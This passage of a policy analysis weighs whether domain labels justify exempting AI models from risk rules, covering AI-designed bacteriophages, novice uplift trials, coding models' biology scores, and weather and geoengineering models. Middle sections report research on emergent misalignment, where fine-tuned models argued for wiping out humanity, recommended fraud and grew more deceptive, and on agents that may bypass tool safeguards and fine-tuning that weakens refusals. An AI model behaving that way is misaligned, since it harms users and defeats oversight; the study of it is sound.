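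The study should therefore make us more confident that AI can write a small, working genome, and slightly more concerned about what later models might do. It gives no direct evidence that any model can design a human pathogen.

It's less clear whether the study meets the committee's condition for a new risk assessment. The new viruses can copy themselves, but the model fails about 94% of the time, so it hardly works "predictably", and the committee didn't say what success rate would count. I think officials should treat the condition as met, because an assessment is a small burden compared with the harm it might help prevent.

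The speed of the change also matters for exemptions. If a regulator had exempted genome models in March 2025 because they couldn't design viruses, it would have needed to revise its main reason by September. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that researchers don't have a good sense of how fast this ability is progressing.

### The sceptical case and the reply

Peppin and colleagues, writing before the bacteriophage study, found no known case of anyone using a biological AI tool to cause real-world harm. They described research on the subject as immature and often speculative, and thought the popular concerns went well beyond the evidence.

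They gave several reasons to expect limited danger from the tools of the time. One was that the tools often failed at the work they were built for. For example, AlphaFold's predicted protein structures were less useful for some drug-design work than structures measured in a laboratory. A tool that works poorly for developing medicines will probably also be an unreliable guide to making something harmful.

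Biological data are also expensive to collect, and companies keep much of the existing data private, so Peppin and colleagues expected slow and irregular progress. They thought the tools took so much expertise to use well that the risk would come mainly from governments and other sophisticated users.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a familiar protein in AlphaFold's database and found the results hard to interpret. This supports the point about expertise, but it is only an anecdote, and software that explains such results in plain language could remove part of the difficulty.

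The main reply to the sceptics is that individual advances may look incremental while their combined trajectory is significant, as Teran (2026) argues in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*. An earlier report, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (O'Prey and Teran), concluded that AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons and increasing the maximum possible harm.

Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps they identified on the path to an attack. Even if a model made each of those four steps only a little easier, it could roughly double the chance of completing all seven. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone has an independent 50% chance of completing each step. The chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8%. If a model raises the chance to 60% at four of the steps, the overall chance rises to about 1.6%.

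Sceptics reasonably answer that a very hard laboratory step keeps the total chance of success low even if it doubles. If one of the other steps has only a 1% chance of success, the total rises from about 0.016% to 0.032%. Whether that increase is acceptable depends on how many people would try and how much harm a success would do, and neither side has good figures for these. Transformer quotes Steph Batalis of Georgetown University, who notes that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, it's hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is what has stopped people.

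The reply also relies mostly on argument rather than measurement. O'Prey and Teran drew their conclusions from a February 2025 exercise in which senior leaders responded to a fictional pandemic engineered by extremists with the help of AI. Experts found the scenario plausible, which is a good reason to prepare for it, but the exercise couldn't measure how much any existing model would help someone engineer a pandemic.

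The two sides disagree less about policy than this suggests. Peppin and colleagues warn that it would be "irresponsible" to read their paper as dismissing the risk. They recommend that researchers pay more attention to models built specifically for biology, and less to general-purpose models as a whole. An exemption for biological models would draw attention away from them, so even the best-known sceptical review gives little support for one.

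### What changed by 2026

The sceptics' argument that biological tools perform badly has weakened, at least for proteins. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), which covers developments up to the start of April, reports that researchers have used AI to design proteins that bind to their targets about as tightly as antibody medicines do. A leading open-source protein design tool is about ten times faster than its predecessor and combines abilities that used to require several models.

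Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that AI-generated designs still often fail. But they point out that testing a batch of them is much faster than creating designs by hand, so an unreliable tool can still speed up research. It can do so for anyone with a laboratory, whatever their intentions.

Some models can reportedly generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. Such a design is a reason for concern, but it isn't a laboratory result. Researchers can't simply make the organism to test the design, because that would be dangerous and could be illegal.

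Progress on viruses has been less even. For the *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, Nikki Teran interviewed or consulted 21 experts in late 2025 and described AI's ability to design new viruses as "preliminary". Some of the experts considered genome models like Evo revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming.

In one set of tests of how well models predict the effects of mutations in viruses, narrow tools built for that purpose generally did better than large models such as Evo 2, a later version of Evo. The spring scan found the same weakness in newer evaluations, where large biological models struggled on cases unlike their training data.

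This result complicates the argument that narrow models are safer. Narrowness makes loss of control less likely, but here it coincided with better performance at a task that might matter to both vaccine designers and malicious users. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Evo 2, because its developers deliberately left many viruses out of its training data, and Teran notes that the large models had no extra training on viral data for these tests.

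Physical barriers also remain. NTI reports that automated laboratories can run particular workflows but can't yet handle the range of tasks a human researcher can. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year*, building large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is also slow and expensive. Many suppliers check DNA orders for dangerous sequences, but these checks are imperfect and largely voluntary.

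The evidence from 2026 shows that the tools are clearly better than those Peppin and colleagues reviewed, and that one of the limits the National Academies described no longer fully applies. But no public laboratory result shows that a specialised model can give someone a working weapon.

### How developers assess their own models

The Arc Institute and the chip company NVIDIA led the development of Evo 2, one of the best-documented cases, and released it in February 2025. They trained it on more than 9 trillion units of DNA and RNA from over 100,000 species. The developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, according to the Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

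They then checked whether leaving out these data had worked. ScienceBlog reports that the model did poorly on viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi, and did no better than chance on some tasks. The team also red-teamed the model, trying to make it produce harmful viral proteins.

The models seem to have kept their useful abilities despite the precautions taken with their training data. Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones in a gene linked to breast cancer, and the bacteriophage team, which took similar precautions, still produced working viruses. Defenders of domain labels would expect this result.

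This doesn't show that the label is reliable, because a second model with the same label, trained on all the data, might do much better on dangerous viruses. A regulator could tell the two apart only by asking about the training data or testing the models.

The exclusion probably also makes Evo 2 less useful for designing vaccines and drugs against human viruses. The model's accuracy on a cancer gene doesn't measure that loss.

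After these checks, the developers published Evo 2's weights, code and training data. Other scientists can therefore verify and build on the work, but users can also retrain the model and perhaps undo the exclusion. Bengio and colleagues caution that many safeguards for biological tools have had little testing. The New York Times states that Evo "can't generate genomes of viruses that could threaten humans", but the tests show only that the released version did badly when its developers tried this.

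Berke told Scientific American that it isn't clear whether a model needs examples of a particular virus to reproduce it or could work it out from more general data. If general data are enough, developers will find it much harder to decide which data to exclude.

The company behind ESM3 left certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences out of the training data for the downloadable version, according to Epoch AI, and offers the larger versions only online. Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, its protein design model.

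In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a language model built for biology and drug discovery, through a programme for trusted users. This restriction suggests that OpenAI did not think a medical purpose was enough to make the model safe, though it may also have had commercial reasons.

Keeping a model closed makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but also harder for them to evaluate. Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, two companies that design drugs with AI, don't give outsiders access to their latest models, and NTI warns that this reduces what anyone else knows about the models' abilities. The protection against misuse may not last long, because other developers can build similar models. Teran reports that an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3 appeared six months after the original, with comparable abilities and a quarter of the training compute.

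Developers mostly make these choices without official guidance. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told The New York Times that the bacteriophage team's precautions were "quite commendable" for that reason. A week before *Science* published the study, the US National Institutes of Health introduced a policy barring experiments that would make biological agents more harmful. The policy doesn't prohibit computer-only work unless it involves an "entity of concern". Hanke pointed out that experts have no agreed way to judge the danger of a virus that has never existed.

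### Few models have any public safety test

Evo 2's developers did much more than most. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's database, only 2.3% had a documented test of whether the model could do something dangerous, and 68% of those were leading general-purpose language models. The remaining models in the database are almost all specialised, and the percentages imply that about nine of them, fewer than one in a hundred, had a documented test.

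The real number could be somewhat higher, because Epoch AI may have missed some tests and companies may run others privately. But even if it were five times as high, more than 95% of the specialised models would still have no public test.

A missing test, like a missing safeguard, may have a harmless explanation, since many models do work with no obvious connection to weapons. More worryingly, Bengio and colleagues note that developers sometimes withhold results because they are sensitive, and that laws and treaties make some experiments risky even for well-intentioned researchers. A missing test could therefore mean that the model is harmless, that nobody checked, or that somebody found a problem and didn't disclose it.

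The absence of bad results is weak evidence that a model is safe, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10 of 1,000 specialised models are hazardous, and developers publish tests for 1% of models whether or not they are hazardous. A model without a published test still has a 1% chance of being hazardous, so the missing test isn't evidence either way.

Now suppose developers choose what to test much better, publishing tests for 10% of the hazardous models but only 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 9 hazardous models among about 989 without a published test, or 0.9%. Even then, the lack of a published test barely lowers the probability that a model is hazardous.

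Hundreds of university models have no safety report from their developers, but a missing test isn't evidence of high risk either. The National Academies committee described a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of biological tools, which is a problem for both sides of the argument.

Even the tests that exist can be hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues point out that evaluations usually examine one tool at a time, but a real project might combine several, so the results could overestimate or underestimate the danger. General-purpose models have been tested far more, yet Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that the tests still provide only limited evidence about whether amateurs could use those models to develop weapons.

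More testing would help, and Evo 2 shows that developers can do some of it cheaply and safely on a computer. But experts told NTI that the field has produced many tests without agreeing how much risk is acceptable. Until regulators decide which results would be too dangerous, a developer could publish an excellent test without knowing whether the model had passed.

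## Capabilities and behaviour that cross from one domain to another

A domain label would be much more useful to a regulator if a language model's abilities and conduct stayed inside the labelled field, but experiments show that they can extend beyond it. A coding model can help with virology, and training a chatbot on medical conversations can change how it talks about other subjects. Language models learn from text on almost every subject before a developer specialises them, so it is normal to see capability transfer, in which ability gained in one domain or from general training shows up in another.

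### Novices with general-purpose chatbots

The leading chatbots are not labelled as biology models, so a rule that uses a model's field to identify biological hazards would miss them. Two studies from February 2026 measured how much chatbots help people with little biological training, and their results seem to conflict.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, either with several leading chatbots or with the internet alone. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one long task each, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest tasks.

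Novices' accuracy was about 5% without chatbots and just over 17% with them. The paper reports this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy was about three and a half times as high with chatbots. Novices with chatbots did better than those without on seven of the eight sets of problems. They also outscored experts on three of the four sets that experts had tried, although the experts had no chatbots and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

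On the eighth set, both groups received the scientific paper they most needed, and the chatbot group did no better (53% against 58%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that having the paper removed the need to search the literature, where a chatbot would have helped. They also mistakenly left a required section out of the instructions, so this explanation is uncertain.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to work on five tasks without human guidance.

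The trial's main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with chatbots did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

The trial does not rule out moderate uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, but there were so few successes that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further at nearly every intermediate step. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that chatbots multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

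Small numbers can't explain the whole difference between the two studies, though. The 95% interval for the main laboratory result has an upper limit of 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, which would be hard to reconcile with a gain of three and a half times, like the one on the computer problems.

A likelier explanation is that a correct answer is enough to pass a computer test but not to complete a laboratory task. The participants still needed practical skill, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows practical techniques better than text does. The chatbots also often got specialised details wrong, and novices may not notice errors or know what to ask next. Tests can hide this problem because experts write the questions, using the right technical terms.

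People also didn't use the chatbots as well as they could have. In the computer study, chatbots working alone often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory, participants who used chatbots more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. The gap between the models' test scores and the practical help they give could therefore narrow as people get better at using them.

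Zhang and colleagues add that about 90% of the participants with chatbots gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion is a little strong, because a participant who doesn't mention a problem may still have had one, and people working through test questions may trigger fewer refusals than someone openly planning an attack.

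Both studies used models from mid-2025, and the leading models are now much more capable. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, which concerns known kinds of weapon rather than novel ones. This is the company's judgement about its own model, not a measurement of what novices can do with it in a laboratory. But Claude Opus 5.5 is a general-purpose model, so a regulator could not have known from a domain label to check it for biological risk.

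### A coding model tested for biological risk

Code World Model writes and reasons about computer code, but Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers chemical and biological risks as well as cybersecurity. Meta chose these areas because its safety framework names both as possible sources of catastrophe, not because of the model's label.

On three tests of practical biology, the model scored 33%, 31% and 24%, compared with 33%, 31% and 22% for human experts. Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored slightly above the experts on all three, though within the margin of error. Neither company was trying to build a biology model. The laboratory trial is a good reason not to treat these scores as proof of practical usefulness, but they do show that a "coding" label is a poor indication of what a language model knows.

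Meta found that Code World Model did no better than three other open models on chemistry and biology. It concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add meaningfully to the existing risk, and published the weights. This approach estimates how much a model adds to what people can already download, which is reasonable for a single release. But if every developer uses the same comparison, each release can pass even when the level of capability they share is too dangerous. Meta also didn't test what a malicious user could achieve by retraining the model, which open weights make possible, though it says it plans to explore this.

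If software-development models had been exempt, nobody would have had to run the biology tests, and a regulator couldn't have known whether the model scored near zero or near expert level. The tests are sets of questions for a model, so they cost far less than an eight-week laboratory trial.

Whether a specialised model is built on a general language model is probably a better guide to how far its capabilities transfer to other domains than the field on its label. A coding model can answer questions about biology because it is a language model with broad training. A model trained only on protein sequences can't advise anyone on chemistry because it lacks that general knowledge.

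### Agents that operate specialised tools

Many biological tools are hard to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a July brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, explains that users often have to choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical output. A general-purpose agent can take over parts of this work. This gives more people access to abilities the tools already have, which matters even if the agent makes no scientific discovery.

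The brief cites a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated seven agents and found that they could carry out initial interactions with such tools. The researchers think this could lower the expertise that a malicious user needs, and they recommend testing whether agents can use the tools for design. Getting a useful design from a tool takes much more than running it, so the finding is early evidence of a lower barrier and does not show that agents can produce anything dangerous.

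Making a tool easier to use can raise the risk of harm without any change to the tool, its label or its hazard. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people can operate a tool and one person in 10,000 would misuse it. The expected number of misusers is 0.1. If agents make the tool usable by 200,000 people, the expected number rises to 20. Most of those 20 would probably fail in the laboratory, as most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial did, so the risk of actual harm would rise, but by much less than 200 times.

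This weakens Peppin and colleagues' argument that specialised tools are too hard for unskilled attackers to use well. A regulator who accepted it would now have to reconsider it each time agents improved, even for tools several years old.

Agents and tools may also make up for each other's weaknesses. In the laboratory trial, chatbots were least reliable on specialised details, which specialised tools handle better. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems trained for biology make significantly fewer such errors. Combining the two still wouldn't give a novice practical laboratory skills.

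Developers of biological tools can't fully control this risk alone. According to the Frontier Model Forum, recent experiments suggest that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, because agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. Agents may also help users restore abilities that a developer removed by leaving sensitive data out of training, which was the main precaution for Evo 2. The brief therefore recommends coordinating safeguards across the general model, the software that runs the agent, the biological tool and the surrounding infrastructure. For riskier work, these could include extra authorisation, logging and human review.

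The brief draws heavily on conversations with experts and doesn't estimate how much agents increase the risk. Much of it describes what agents "may" do. It treats many analysis and quality-control tools as less of a concern, so it gives no reason to treat every biological tool as dangerous once an agent can run it. But it recommends testing agents and tools together, because separate tests can miss what the combination can do.

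### Bad medical advice and broad misbehaviour

Behaviour can cross domains too. Developers often make a medical chatbot by fine-tuning a general-purpose model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. One would expect this to change little besides the model's medical answers.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure computer code. The model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and in some answers it argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

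Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For each field they generated 6,000 questions and wrote three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They counted a model as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

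GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of these fields, but not after training on correct ones. A version trained on bad car maintenance advice recommended bank robbery and fraud to a user who needed money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, which is worrying because a developer is more likely to overlook them.

The label "health" therefore covered both training data that made the model misaligned and training data that did not. Correct health data could even repair a misaligned model. After the researchers briefly trained the insecure-code model on good health advice, only 0.5% of its answers were still misaligned.

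The researchers think this happens because a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, from its original training text. Training it to give bad advice strengthens the malicious characters, because they are more likely to give such advice. The model then behaves like them on other subjects. To support this explanation, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to toxic characters, and showed that strengthening or weakening that pattern made GPT-4o more or less misaligned.

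This matters for loss of control, because a medical chatbot built on a general-purpose model could acquire harmful tendencies through careless training.

### When the effect fails to appear

Not every model is susceptible to emergent misalignment. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause it, then measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on subjects outside the training field. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average change ranged from 0.57 for one model to 0.001 for another. The model that barely changed has an unusual design, and the researchers suspect that their training method hardly reached the parts that matter.

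The researchers also trained models on the same questions with good answers, and those models barely changed. This is strong evidence that the bad answers cause the effect, rather than the subject or the act of fine-tuning. Willingness to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm rose the least of the eight behaviours, by no more than 0.18 on average in any model, while deception rose in all eight models. Emergent misalignment therefore seems a bigger problem for trust in a model than for weapons risk. The researchers trained each combination only once, so the exact figures could change if someone repeated the work.

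The rest of the training data also matters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes two models trained on equal parts bad medical advice and ordinary chat, both of which showed negligible emergent misalignment. Yet Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found mild misalignment in GPT-4o when only a quarter of its health examples were wrong and the rest were correct. The studies used different models and mixed the bad advice with different kinds of data, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

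A real medical developer would not deliberately train a chatbot on dangerous advice, and a dataset with a quarter of its answers wrong would be unusually poor. When the OpenAI team trained models on ordinary data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. These experiments are mostly a warning about errors, sabotage and poor quality control, and don't show that typical medical training makes models malicious.

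### What makes training data harmful

Training on false but harmless answers can also make a model misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly the model had disbelieved the answers before training, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers on unrelated questions was 4% after training on mildly wrong answers and over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. Training on correct answers left the model's usual rate unchanged.

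The researchers then taught the model single false facts about current events. The model became most misaligned when it stated the false fact but still represented the true one internally. For 11 of the 12 facts, it became less misaligned if the training data described a coherent world in which the false fact was true. The researchers think the cause is the inconsistency between what the model states and what it still represents as true.

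If they are right, the difference between harmful and ordinary medical data is mainly whether the answers conflict with what the model has already learned. A set of correct answers about poisons could be safe in this respect, and a set of false answers about recipes could be harmful. (The answers about poisons might still increase the model's hazard in the ordinary way, by teaching it something dangerous.)

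Medicine poses a particular difficulty because its advice changes. A developer who updates a chatbot with a new guideline is training it to contradict older advice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to distinguish a true update from a falsehood, but the facts they tested were false, so genuine medical updates may not have the same effect. Their results suggest that including the reasons for a new guideline in the training data, and not just the new answer, would be an easy precaution.

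A regulator who screens the data for dangerous content may not catch the problem. Content filters flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, compared with at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

### Ordinary medical training and refusals

Refusing harmful requests is an important safeguard for chatbots, and training a model on correct medical data could still weaken it. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether this happens.

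Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. Training on general instruction data (everyday requests with helpful answers) usually raised compliance with harmful requests, typically by 15 to 22 percentage points. Training on medical exam questions changed compliance by no more than a few points.

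One of those models, Meta's small open-weight Llama-3.1-8B, complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests after training on medical exam questions. But *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same model refused only 62% to 67% of harmful requests after training on the same kind of questions. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on medical data reduced the average refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B by 24 percentage points and that of a smaller Llama model by 16.

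Differences in measurement could explain much of this. In Seth and colleagues' study, a single medical version of Llama-3.1-8B refused about 80% of the harmful requests in one standard test and 22% in another. Chance also affects the results. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training on the same model, compliance differed by as much as 26 points. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) therefore recommends repeating both the training and the tests before drawing conclusions about a fine-tuned model.

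The form of the data may matter more than its subject. Seth and colleagues trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. It did as well as before on medical exam questions, but its refusal rate on one test fell 29.5 points from 87%. Conversations like these resemble general instruction data, because somebody asks for help and always gets it, whereas exam questions teach a model to pick an answer. This explanation would fit Cao and colleagues' results, but not the large drop that *RefusalGuard* found with exam questions.

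Medical training does not reliably make a model safer for patients. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave models instructions that would breach medical ethics if a simulated hospital robot carried them out. They compared 14 medical models with the general models they were built from and found that the medical training had no significant overall safety benefit.

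Two smaller comparisons found that medical versions of models were less safe than the originals. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two models with their medically fine-tuned versions and found that safety scores fell from 5.60 to 4.50 in one pair and from 6.40 to 4.85 in the other. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of one model did worse than the original on every safety measure. For example, it made biased judgements in 13 of 40 cases, compared with 6 of 40 for the original, although a gap of that size could still be chance.

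These findings matter for an exemption because a medical chatbot can keep the general knowledge of the model it was built from while losing some of that model's refusals. If regulators assess the original model and then exempt the medical version because of its label, nobody has to check whether the medical version's safeguards still work.

Cao and colleagues' results give some reason to think that developers can repair the damage. Even the model versions that complied with most harmful requests still distinguished harmful from harmless ones internally, so developers would not have to teach them the difference again. But developers first need to know that refusals have weakened. Seth and colleagues conclude that developers should test each finished model instead of judging it by its field. In their study, training on code reduced one model's refusal rate by 0.3 points and another's by 64.5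 points.

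## Weather and climate models

A weather model takes in numbers that describe the atmosphere and returns numbers that describe it a few hours later. Nobody can ask it questions or give it instructions, so unlike a medical chatbot, it has no refusals to lose. If a beneficial domain label justifies an exemption for any kind of model, it should do so for weather models.

### What goes in and what comes out

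Microsoft's Aurora is one of the best-documented AI weather models. Its developers explain in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma et al., 2024) that it takes two snapshots of the atmosphere, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. For a ten-day forecast, it runs this step 40 times, using its own predictions as new input.

*MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI weather models during the South Asian monsoon, lists Aurora's outputs as temperature, wind and pressure near the surface, plus temperature, wind, humidity and altitude at 13 pressure levels in the atmosphere. Wind takes two numbers, so each point on the map has 69 values. The points are a quarter of a degree apart, so the map has about a million of them, and each six-hour step produces roughly 70 million numbers.

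None of those numbers is an instruction, and the model can't act on any of them.

However, Microsoft publishes Aurora's weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them, so the list of outputs describes only the versions Microsoft released. A regulator would also want to know what other people could turn the model into.

### Transfer within Earth science

Bodnar and colleagues trained Aurora on more than a million hours of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it for four narrower tasks and compared its results with those of the systems forecasters already used. Each "target" in the table is one quantity at one forecast time.

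| Job | Compared with | Targets on which Aurora did as well or better |
|---|---|---|
| Air pollution, 5 days ahead | European simulation of atmospheric chemistry | 74% |
| Ocean waves, 10 days ahead | Leading conventional wave model | 86% |
| Paths of tropical cyclones, 5 days ahead | Official forecasts from seven centres | 100% |
| Fine-scale weather, 10 days ahead | Leading conventional weather model | 92% |

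Each job took a small team four to eight weeks, whereas a conventional model usually takes years to develop. According to Microsoft's *Aurora Forecasting*, fine-tuning takes about 5 days on 8 processors, while the original training took two and a half weeks on 32. Fine-tuning therefore uses about 7% as many processor-days as the original training (40 compared with 560).

The fine-tuned model improved on one trained from scratch by an average of 54% for air pollution and 25% for fine-scale weather. This is clearly capability transfer from the original training, and it happens because wind carries smoke and raises waves.

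The air-pollution result calls for some caution because the team judged Aurora against the European system's own best estimates of past pollution. The score therefore measures how well Aurora reproduces those estimates, which isn't quite the same as predicting what people breathe. The European system was also better at forecasting pollution near the ground 12 hours ahead.

Other groups have since applied Aurora to tasks further from forecasting. Microsoft's *Aurora 1.5*, which announces a newer version, describes a project with the company Terradot to estimate how much carbon dioxide crushed rock removes from the air in the field. The project uses Aurora's internal representations of the weather.

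Aurora is therefore less narrow than "weather" suggests, and Microsoft lists generality first among its differences from other weather models. Hopkins argues that ESM3's generality within one science is enough to bring it under the EU's rules. By that reasoning Aurora might qualify too, although the Commission's guidelines list weather models as out of scope. But all of Aurora's documented tasks involve estimating the state of the air, the sea or the land, while ESM3 can propose new molecules for someone to make. That difference probably matters more to hazard than the number of tasks a model can do.

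### Military forecasts and storm steering

There seems to be no published case of anyone adapting a weather model to a hazardous use. This is only mildly reassuring, because few people seem to have looked. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) observes that developers generally release the leading models openly because nobody has raised significant security concerns.

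Armed forces can use a forecast without adapting anything. Albon (2025) reports in *For Air Force weather experts, the cloud is the future* that a US Air Force unit supplies weather tools to the military and intelligence agencies. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *WindBorne steers an engine-free balloon into a typhoon's eye* that WindBorne, a balloon company that also has an AI weather model, won an Air Force deal potentially worth $49 million in October 2026. In an opinion piece, *El Nino is a threat indicator*, Conger (2026) argues that seasonal forecasts can give commanders months of notice of disruption.

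AI probably changes the military value of weather forecasts only a little, because the richest armed forces already had good ones. Poorer forces may gain more, since an AI model can produce a forecast in under ten minutes on a single computer. But Aurora, an AI weather model, still needs an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere from conventional weather systems, so its users depend on the same observations as everyone else.

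The research that comes closest to a worrying transfer has a protective purpose. Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) used Aurora to study whether small, well-timed disturbances could divert destructive weather, and they shifted a hurricane's track in simulation. They want to steer such weather "towards a harmless area" (ASU News, *'Weather jiujitsu' could help us combat extreme weather*, 2026).

Governments hoped to modify the weather long before AI. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) mentions Project Stormfury, in which aircraft seeded hurricanes to try to weaken them, and a current Japanese programme that aims to make heavy rain less intense by 2050.

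Moving a real storm, unlike a simulated one, would require somebody to create the disturbance in real air. Part of the simulated effect could also come from the software. Imgrund and colleagues found that tiny changes to the input of GenCast, Google's weather model, could make it forecast hurricanes that would not happen. If Aurora is sensitive in the same way, a disturbance that moves a storm in the model might have no effect on a real one.

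If steering the weather ever worked, a state could misuse it. The ENMOD Convention, which opened for signature in 1977, already bans hostile use of techniques that deliberately manipulate natural processes. It followed Operation Popeye, in which the US military seeded clouds during the Vietnam War to hinder enemy movements. According to the Red Cross factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (ICRC, 2026), the ban applies only if the technique harms another member state and the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, and "long-lasting" means months or about a season.

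The treaty has the same weakness as domain labels because both depend on purpose. Air University's *Geoengineering and Security in the Indo-Pacific* points out that any state can justify geoengineering by claiming peaceful intent. The treaty's members last held a review conference in 1992, and when the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted another, fewer than ten said yes. AI didn't cause either problem, and a better weather model would not fix them.

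### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space, for example by releasing fine particles high in the atmosphere. Nobody does this on a large scale, so researchers study it mainly through climate simulations, which are slow and need a lot of computing power. An emulator, an AI model that imitates such a simulation, can greatly reduce the computing power this research needs.

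*Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019) proposed using a fast emulator to train an AI system to control the release of particles. In *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025), Irvin, Han and colleagues assembled more than 33,000 simulated years from ten climate models to train an emulator. They included 39 geoengineering simulations, which they describe as a first for such a dataset, and released all the data publicly.

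Sources disagree about whether this adds to the danger. ACCF (2026), an American advocacy think tank, warns that AI could increase solar geoengineering's potential as a weapon, one that could change rainfall across borders without it being clear who was responsible. *SRM & Security* (2026), from SRM360 and the Center for Climate & Security, rejects the idea that solar geoengineering could be a direct weapon, because the methods are too imprecise to target individual countries. A state could still use them as a complicated and expensive way to cause general disruption. But a programme large enough to affect global temperatures would need millions of tonnes of particles and repeated flights by unusual aircraft, which other countries would notice.

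ACCF's argument about AI is the weaker one because the imprecision is physical. The particles would spread around the world no matter how well software planned the flights.

AI could matter more in the arguments that follow a geoengineering programme. If a drought came after the programme, the countries affected might blame it, and emulators that need little computing power would give every government simulations to cite. Better simulations could also prevent some mistakes. The Council of the European Union's *Geoengineering playing the sorcerer's apprentice* describes large-scale models, which AI makes possible, as essential for understanding and managing the effects of geoengineering.

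American legislators have concentrated on physical geoengineering rather than simulations of it. Just Security counts 34 states that have proposed bans on solar geoengineering, three of which have passed them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that many of the bills cover outdoor research and deployment. These seem the right activities to restrict, since running a simulation doesn't itself cool the climate.

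### Failure, tampering and missing tests

Accidents are a more realistic danger than weapons. UC Santa Cruz describes a study in which AI weather models, because they learn from past patterns, often failed to forecast rare, unprecedented events such as Category 5 hurricanes. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still outperform AI for extreme weather forecasts* reports a similar weakness.

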